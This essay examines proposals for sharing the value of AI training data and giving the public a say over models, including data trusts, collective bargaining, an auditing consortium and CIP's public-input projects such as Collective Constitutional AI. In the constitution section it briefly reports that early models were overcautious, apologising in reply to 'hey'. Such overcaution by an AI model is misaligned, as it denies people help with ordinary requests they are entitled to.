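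Companies still pay people for that sort of knowledge. Contractors such as Surge AI and Mercor recruit doctors, lawyers and programmers to write examples and grade models' answers. This market is good evidence that new human data remains valuable, so the premise is at least partly right. However, the workers receive wages or fees rather than a stake in the model. Many may prefer this, because a wage is more certain than a share in a model that will be obsolete in a year. They also have little choice, because even a developer that badly needs doctors seldom needs any particular one.

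A copyright case about song lyrics shows the same weakness on a larger scale. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026), Anthropic told the court that it had trained its model Claude on the lyrics along with billions of other copyrighted items, and that it had no particular need for the lyrics. Even a large music publisher would struggle to negotiate a stake in a model with a company that believes this.

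The publishers argued that Anthropic's claim that it does not need their lyrics undermined its own fair-use defence (PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics*, 2026). If courts accept that, AI companies will have to choose between admitting that they need a work and weakening their fair-use defence for copying it. By the end of October 2026, the judge had seemed open at one hearing to the idea that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use (Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*) and had called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" at a later one (Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*).

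### Bargaining and owning together

If contributors have little leverage because each is replaceable, they could negotiate as a group. RadicalxChange, a group that campaigns for paying people for their data, makes this case in *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026). A few developers buy training data from hundreds of millions of people, so prices reflect bargaining power more than the value of the work. Yet antitrust law, which is meant to stop companies from fixing prices, may also stop writers or photographers from agreeing on terms.

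RadicalxChange wants a "safe harbor" that would let groups of rightsholders negotiate jointly with large AI developers and go to binding arbitration if talks fail. It models the proposal on the Capper-Volstead Act of 1922, which allowed American farmers to sell through cooperatives. RadicalxChange reports that the Trump administration, in its legislative framework for AI, also urges Congress to permit collective negotiation.

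The plan has the advantage of not requiring anyone to resolve the fair-use question first, but the answer still affects a group's bargaining power. If training is fair use, a company that already has a lawful copy of members' work can train on it even if the group refuses to sell. The group would have most power over new work, or over work that its members keep behind a login. That could encourage more of the enclosure that Huang and Siddarth wanted to avoid.

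Alan Chan, Herbie Bradley and Nitarshan Rajkumar propose a plan better suited to the wider public. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes a public data trust that would collect training data from the Internet and license it to commercial developers for a percentage of their revenue. The trust would act for everyone, so nobody would need to work out who wrote which sentence. Because developers can collect the same pages themselves, Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar also suggest regulation, checks on what developers train on, and incentives to use the trust's data. Without the regulation, it's hard to see why a company would pay.

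In a later paper, *Predistribution over Redistribution*, Huang and Manning (2024) argue more broadly for "predistribution", which means spreading ownership and opportunity before the profits arise. They prefer this to the Windfall Clause, a proposal under which AI companies would promise to donate part of any extremely large profits. They object that the clause would take effect only once a company had become powerful enough to ignore or overturn it. Their suggestions include better pay and bargaining power for the people whose labour goes into AI, public listings of AI companies, and shared computing resources.

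They also calculate that a company with profits equal to 10% of world output would donate only about 1.81% of those profits under the Clause's example schedule. This appears to be a mistake. The schedule takes 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output and 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, so the company would donate 0.9 × 0.01 + 9 × 0.20 = 1.809% of *world output*, or about 18% of its profits. That is a substantial tax, although it doesn't answer their objection about power.

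The economist Ravi Kanbur, in *Is Predistribution Superior to Redistribution?*, is more sceptical of predistribution in general. He examines three common arguments for it: that taxes and transfers weaken incentives, that predistribution is morally more legitimate, and that it is easier to sustain politically. He concludes that the case for robust redistribution is as strong as ever. Huang and Manning accept that redistribution may be necessary as well as predistribution. If companies used people's data years ago, redistribution may be the only option left, because the time to negotiate has passed.

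Public ownership is a partial exception, since a government can acquire shares on behalf of people who never made a deal. RadicalxChange describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would move half the equity of large AI developers into a fund paying every American a dividend. This would reach the general public in only one country, although people all over the world wrote the training data. RadicalxChange also warns against simply handing out shares. When Russia did so in the 1990s, well-placed buyers soon bought them cheaply from ordinary people.

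Anthropic apparently considered a form of data ownership as early as 2021. RadicalxChange reports that a memo from that year, "An Economic Model for Compensating Data Producers", circulated among the company's leaders and became public as an exhibit in *Bartz*. The memo proposed treating a trained model rather like a company, in which the people who supplied data would hold equity in proportion to their contributions. AI companies would grant the equity voluntarily at first, and it would eventually become a legal right.

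These details come from RadicalxChange, which has long argued for the same idea, and its accounts of who wrote the memo differ. *Anthropic's Unsealed Memo Validates Data Dignity* (2026) credited the framework to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. RadicalxChange's later essay says that nobody knows who wrote the memo and that Amodei commented in the margins. This evidence is too weak to treat the memo as company policy.

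If the quotations are accurate, Amodei identified the main obstacle, warning that the plan might fail because of "collective action problems or blunt government action". A company that gives away part of its model has to compete with others that train on the same material without giving anything in return. RadicalxChange says that no AI company has built such a scheme or publicly proposed one in the five years since.

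## How would the public gain a say over the models, and what has CIP built since?

Huang and Siddarth propose a consortium partly to avoid the problem of competitors who contribute nothing, because companies would act together. They argue that groups that fund a shared institution have often solved commons problems, while people acting separately seldom have. They mention the World Wide Web Consortium, which has set technical standards since the web's early years, and a coalition that develops ways to certify where images and videos came from.

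### The consortium

AI companies would support the consortium with membership fees and staff time. Huang and Siddarth thought companies might do this voluntarily, since common standards are useful and joining would make them look good. If companies didn't, governments could pay through grants or a data dividend, although Huang and Siddarth considered regulation unlikely.

The consortium would monitor how generative models affect the web, for example whether they spread misinformation. It would audit both models and the products that use them, since one company often trains a model and another sells it. It would set standards for what companies disclose about their data. It would also develop shared tools for filtering out poor data and detecting AI-written text, because otherwise only the richest companies might have good ones. Auditing doesn't strictly need a consortium, but Huang and Siddarth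 wanted to include auditors because their industry barely existed in 2023.

"Generative AI and the Digital Commons" warns that established companies could write standards to suit themselves. As a safeguard, it proposes that the people in charge should not all come from AI companies and should broadly represent different interests. This safeguard is rather weak because the companies would still provide the funding, and a member that disliked an audit could leave and stop paying its fee.

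In *Governing the Commons* (1990), which Huang and Siddarth cite, Ostrom identified eight "design principles" that long-lasting commons tended to share. Huang and Siddarth don't go through these principles, but a comparison with them helps to show what else is missing.

| Ostrom's principle | What the consortium offers |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Little: no account of who must join |
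| Rules that suit local conditions | Some: separate consortia could serve companies that train models and companies that deploy them |
| A say in the rules for the people they affect | Some: leaders should represent different interests |
| Monitoring by people who answer to the users | Monitoring and audits, but no account of whom the monitors answer to |
| Penalties that grow with repeated offences | None |
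| Cheap ways to settle disputes | None |
| Government acceptance of the group's right to organise | Not discussed |
| Smaller bodies within larger ones | Possible, if specialised consortia worked together |

The lack of penalties is probably the most serious gap. A farmer who takes irrigation water out of turn might pay a small fine the first time and a larger one the next. If auditors found that a company's model was filling shopping sites with invented reviews, the consortium could publish the finding, but the proposal gives it no power to fine the company or make it change the model. Expelling the company would only free it from further audits.

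Boundaries are also difficult, because anyone can download an open model and run it without joining anything. In many of Ostrom's cases, the people who used a resource also looked after it, so they had good reason to watch one another. But in the digital commons, companies take a great deal and volunteers do the maintenance, and only the companies can afford membership fees.

### Who checks the models now?

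No organisation does all four of the consortium's jobs, but several now work on audits. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading AI developers, has the industry funding that Huang and Siddarth imagined but not the outside leadership. According to its report on third-party assessments, member companies bring in outsiders "where appropriate" to supplement their own teams' work, so each company decides whether an outsider examines its model.

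CIP instead helped to organise the evaluators. In *Democracy and AI*, a review of its work in 2025, it describes itself as a co-creator of a forum for independent evaluators and lists AEF-1, a set of minimum standards for their work, among its publications. Transluce's invitation to the forum's public launch, *AI Evaluator Forum*, describes the forum as a network of leading evaluation organisations that work in the public interest.

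SecureBio, a biosecurity group that helped write AEF-1, says it meets the standard's requirement for adequate access by testing unreleased models in a form as close as possible to the one the public will get, with the same tools and settings. It has also published reports on its tests independently of the developers. The company still controls the model, but a common standard makes it easier for an evaluator to turn down a company that offers too little access, provided other evaluators turn it down too.

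Miles Brundage, whom Huang and Siddarth thank in their paper, co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a think tank that launched in January 2026. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that it aims to make outside audits of the most advanced AI "effective and universal". In such an audit, an outside organisation would check a developer's safety and security claims and compare the developer's practices with relevant standards.

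In July 2023, seven AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, promised the White House that independent experts would do some of the security testing of their models before release. The promise was voluntary, and a company that chooses its own testers can usually replace them with more lenient ones.

All this resembles the auditing part of the consortium, but there is little reason to credit Huang and Siddarth, who noted that many people were already calling for audits. The newer organisations also concentrate on different dangers. Testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon doesn't show whether it is drawing volunteers away from Wikipedia. Academic researchers have studied that kind of harm one site at a time, without the permanent monitoring body that Huang and Siddarth wanted.

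### Data from the companies

Huang and Siddarth also want companies to put good data back into the commons, either by custom or because rules require it. A company could publish the datasets it trains on. It could also deposit usage records for each new model with a body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and standards. The repository would protect users' privacy but let researchers compare models over time and look for effects on jobs. Companies would have to explain how they sampled and processed the records, and outsiders would check them.

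Some of this data would directly help competitors. A small developer could use another company's labelled collection of harmful requests to make its own model safer, without collecting thousands of examples itself. Huang and Siddarth count greater competition among the benefits, but it gives the company that paid for the labels a reason not to share them.

Training data is harder to publish. A company may have a decent fair-use argument for copying a million books to train a model, but it would have a much weaker one for putting them all online. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish only a summary of their training data. Under the European Commission's 2025 template, the summary must list the main sources and the web domains that supplied the most material. It doesn't include the data itself, so nobody can use it to train a model, but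 a publisher can use it to see whether a company scraped its site heavily.

The Anthropic Economic Index is closer to the proposed usage records. For its first paper, *Which Economic Tasks Are Performed with AI?* (2025), Handa, Tamkin and colleagues used a privacy-preserving system to sort millions of Claude conversations by the kind of work they involved. Anthropic published the figures but not the conversations. Huang, who had moved to Anthropic, co-wrote the paper.

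Her involvement is a personal link between the proposal and the index, though it doesn't show that one led to the other. The index also has no equivalent of NIST. Anthropic decides what to count and when to publish, and outside researchers cannot check the sorting against the conversations.

### Asking people who build the commons

Neither proposal involves much consultation of the public, which CIP has mostly done through Alignment Assemblies. In these, it gathers people's views on an AI question, usually online, and passes them to a body that can act on them. CIP ran the first in March 2023 with delegates to the US State Department's Summit for Democracy. It later ran others with Taiwan's digital ministry and with OpenAI. In the OpenAI assembly, Americans ranked the risks of language models.

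The assemblies typically use Polis, an online platform where participants vote on short statements and add their own. The software groups people who voted alike and picks out statements with support in every group.

In October 2023 Creative Commons used this method, with CIP's support, at its summit in Mexico City to ask how it should respond when companies train AI on works under its licences. Creative Commons' *What does the CC Community Think about Regulating Generative AI?* reports that 25 people cast 604 votes and the software found three groups. "Moat Protectors" (16%) wanted the organisation to concentrate on its existing expertise and supported noncommercial AI training in the public interest. "AI Oversight Maximalists" (36%) wanted it to do nearly everything, including lobbying and writing licences for models. "Equitable Benefit Seekers" (32%) wanted communities to control the use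 of their traditional knowledge and share in profits from the commons.

Those percentages correspond to four, nine and eight people. Creative Commons acknowledges that the sample was too small to represent its community, so the assembly is better evidence of which positions exist than of how many people hold them.

CIP's accounts of what the assembly produced differ slightly. Its *AI and the Commons* credits the process with seven principles for regulating generative AI, while its *A Roadmap to Democratic AI* (2024) credits the assembly with six. According to Creative Commons' *Making AI Work for Creators and the Commons* (2023), the seven principles emerged from a one-day workshop on the eve of the summit and from conversations over the next three days. The assembly may have contributed to those conversations, but it was probably not the main source of the principles. The six could be a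 separate list or a miscount.

In early 2024, Open Future, a European think tank, put the seven principles to a larger group, together with Creative Commons and the Colombian organisation Fundación Karisma. CIP advised on the design. Hong and Tarkowski (2024) report in *Alignment Assembly on AI and the Commons* that 265 people from more than 40 countries cast 13,327 votes. Public investment in computing had 88% support, and public investment in training datasets had 87%. On sharing, 77% agreed that AI developers must share the benefits they derive from the commons and copyrighted works with all contributors.

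That last answer bears on the question of obligation that Huang and Siddarth had left open. Although 61% of the participants who described their habits regularly used open licences, a large majority of voters thought contributors should benefit. The participants came mostly from the "open movement", the activists, librarians, programmers and others who promote free knowledge, so we can't infer from their answers what a typical Reddit user thinks. They also didn't settle how much anyone should receive.

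Only 48% agreed that the law must allow noncommercial training on copyrighted works in the public interest, with 16% against and 34% unsure. Hong and Tarkowski regard this as a major shift, since exceptions for text and data mining have long been one of the movement's main goals. It is also hard to reconcile with the support for public AI, because a public model would need training data.

The software divided 211 of the participants into "Interventionists" (74%), who saw generative AI as exploiting creators and wanted regulation to protect the commons, and "Regulatory Skeptics" (26%), who were more hopeful about AI and thought copyright was often the wrong tool. About half of the self-described AI experts were Regulatory Skeptics, compared with about a fifth of those who claimed only some understanding. The experts may have seen practical problems that others missed, or people who like AI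 may be more likely to become experts in it.

### A constitution from the public

CIP's best-known assembly tried to change a model's behaviour directly. In Anthropic's "Constitutional AI" method, a model compares two possible answers to a prompt and picks the one that better fits a written principle. Anthropic then trains the chatbot to prefer such answers. CIP explains in *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* that it chose the method because the public could write and understand the principles.

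Huang, Liao and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults for *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). The sample broadly matched the population by age, gender, income and region, but included only people with some familiarity with generative AI, because others had found the task confusing in pilots. Participants contributed 1,127 statements, which CIP's moderators cut to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and requests that training could not satisfy.

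Polis found two opinion groups. To choose among the statements, the researchers multiplied the estimated chance that a member of one group would agree by the same figure for the other:

consensus score = P(agree, group A) × P(agree, group B).

They kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cutoff at a score of about 0.723. A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other would have narrowly missed, because its score would be 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

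*Alignment as Jurisprudence*, a 2026 paper on AI and law, objects that adopting the principles most participants choose is a kind of majority rule.

The objection is only partly right. Group A was nearly twice the size of group B, so a statement that everyone in A and 30% of B supported would have had about 75% support overall, but it would have scored only 0.30 and failed. However, the score protects a minority only if the software recognises it as a group. Disabled people, for example, would not have had this protection if their votes were divided between A and B.

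The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one from the public and one from Anthropic. About half of the ideas in the two documents overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

The models were about equally capable. On a broad test of knowledge, the public model scored 72.3% and the standard model 72.4%. On school mathematics, they scored 85.6% and 85.2% respectively. The public model showed less bias in all nine categories of a test of social stereotypes. Anthropic calls this difference "clear but small" in *Collective Constitutional AI*, its blog post about the experiment.

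On political survey questions, the public model's answers were two to three percentage points less like those of Americans across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. Participants had asked for impartiality, so this may be what they wanted, though it would be a failure if the aim were a model that mirrors the public. The researchers had no direct measure of how faithfully either model followed its constitution.

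Engineers also made important decisions that participants never voted on. Early versions of the models were so cautious about harm that they answered "hey" with an apology. The team fixed this by giving less weight to the training data on harmlessness, and Anthropic writes that the weighting mattered much more than it had expected. The team also doubted that it could have trained the models without close help from the method's inventors. An outside group with a public constitution would have struggled to train a model on it without an AI company's help.

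In its Roadmap, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) overstates its influence on Anthropic's Claude 3, released in March 2024, writing that the model "was based on the constitution we created". According to Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family*, most of Claude's principles were the same as those the company had published in May 2023. The one principle it added from the public process tells Claude to be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities.

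Getting one principle into a commercial product is more than most public consultations on AI have achieved. But Anthropic chose which principle to adopt and had no duty to keep it. In January 2026 the company published a new constitution. Fortune (2026) reported that the document reflects the company's current thinking and will change.

### What became of the commons agenda?

In the Roadmap, CIP calls public input "necessary but not sufficient" and writes that democratic AI should be good for people, not just ask them "questions at regular intervals". It suggests that further commitments from companies to limit or redistribute their profits might improve people's lives more than democratic input would.

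That document keeps much of the 2023 agenda. CIP recommends data cooperatives and trusts, public investment in data and computing, and rules that make AI companies share data about how people use their models. It also proposes permanent councils within AI companies to represent the public. But most of its suggestions about ownership and institutions appear under the last of six priorities. The first is training models on the public's preferences. CIP's list of its work from the previous year includes five Alignment Assemblies and a collaboration with the UK's AI Safety Institute, but no data cooperative.

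The Collective Intelligence Project devotes most of its review of 2025 to two projects, Global Dialogues and Weval. Through Global Dialogues, it asks people around the world what they want from AI. In 2025 it held six rounds with more than 10,000 participants from over 70 countries. Weval is a platform that turns such preferences, or the knowledge of local experts, into tests for AI models.

For one of these tests, about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives discussed what makes a chatbot politically biased. They produced 400 prompts and 107 criteria for judging the answers, with more than 70% agreement across political groups. In another test, before local elections in Sri Lanka, most models gave generic answers to practical questions about voting and local government, even when the question supplied the local context.

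These are useful things to know, and an AI company's own staff might never have thought to test for them. Public input can also produce findings that are awkward for an organisation that wants to use public opinion to strengthen democracy. In the Global Dialogues, 58% of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than their local elected representatives.

CIP says its evaluations influenced how companies tuned and released models in 2025, but it doesn't name a model that changed as a result. It lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft Research and Mistral among its partners and Google's charitable arm among its funders. A small nonprofit may need such relationships to get anything done, but they raise the same worry about capture that Huang and Siddarth had about their consortium, because CIP now helps evaluate products made by some of the companies it works with.

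The review contains nothing about data cooperatives, data trusts or shares for contributors. The nearest thing is a programme in India with the data company Karya and Microsoft Research, in which workers write and evaluate queries in 11 languages. CIP pays them for each task, but they get no stake in the models. In 2023 Huang and Siddarth applied the idea of a fiduciary duty to organisations that hold private data, but CIP now wants AI agents that act for people to follow fiduciary rules.

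CIP's plans for 2026 include testing whether models are truthful and reason in good faith, and working with Anthropic and Karya to evaluate legal and agricultural advice in India. It hopes that by 2027 several governments and AI companies will use Global Dialogues and Weval when they decide whether to release or buy a model.

CIP has pursued public input much further than shared ownership. It has never announced that it was giving up on shared ownership, and it explains its priorities only briefly. In the Roadmap, it describes itself as "an R&D lab at heart" to explain why it leaves out subjects such as labour movements and the welfare state. It also admits that experiments with new institutions are "less straightforward" than its other work. Another, simpler reason is probably that an AI company can try out a public consultation for a few months and keep whatever it likes, but can't easily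 take back a share of its profits or a seat on its board.
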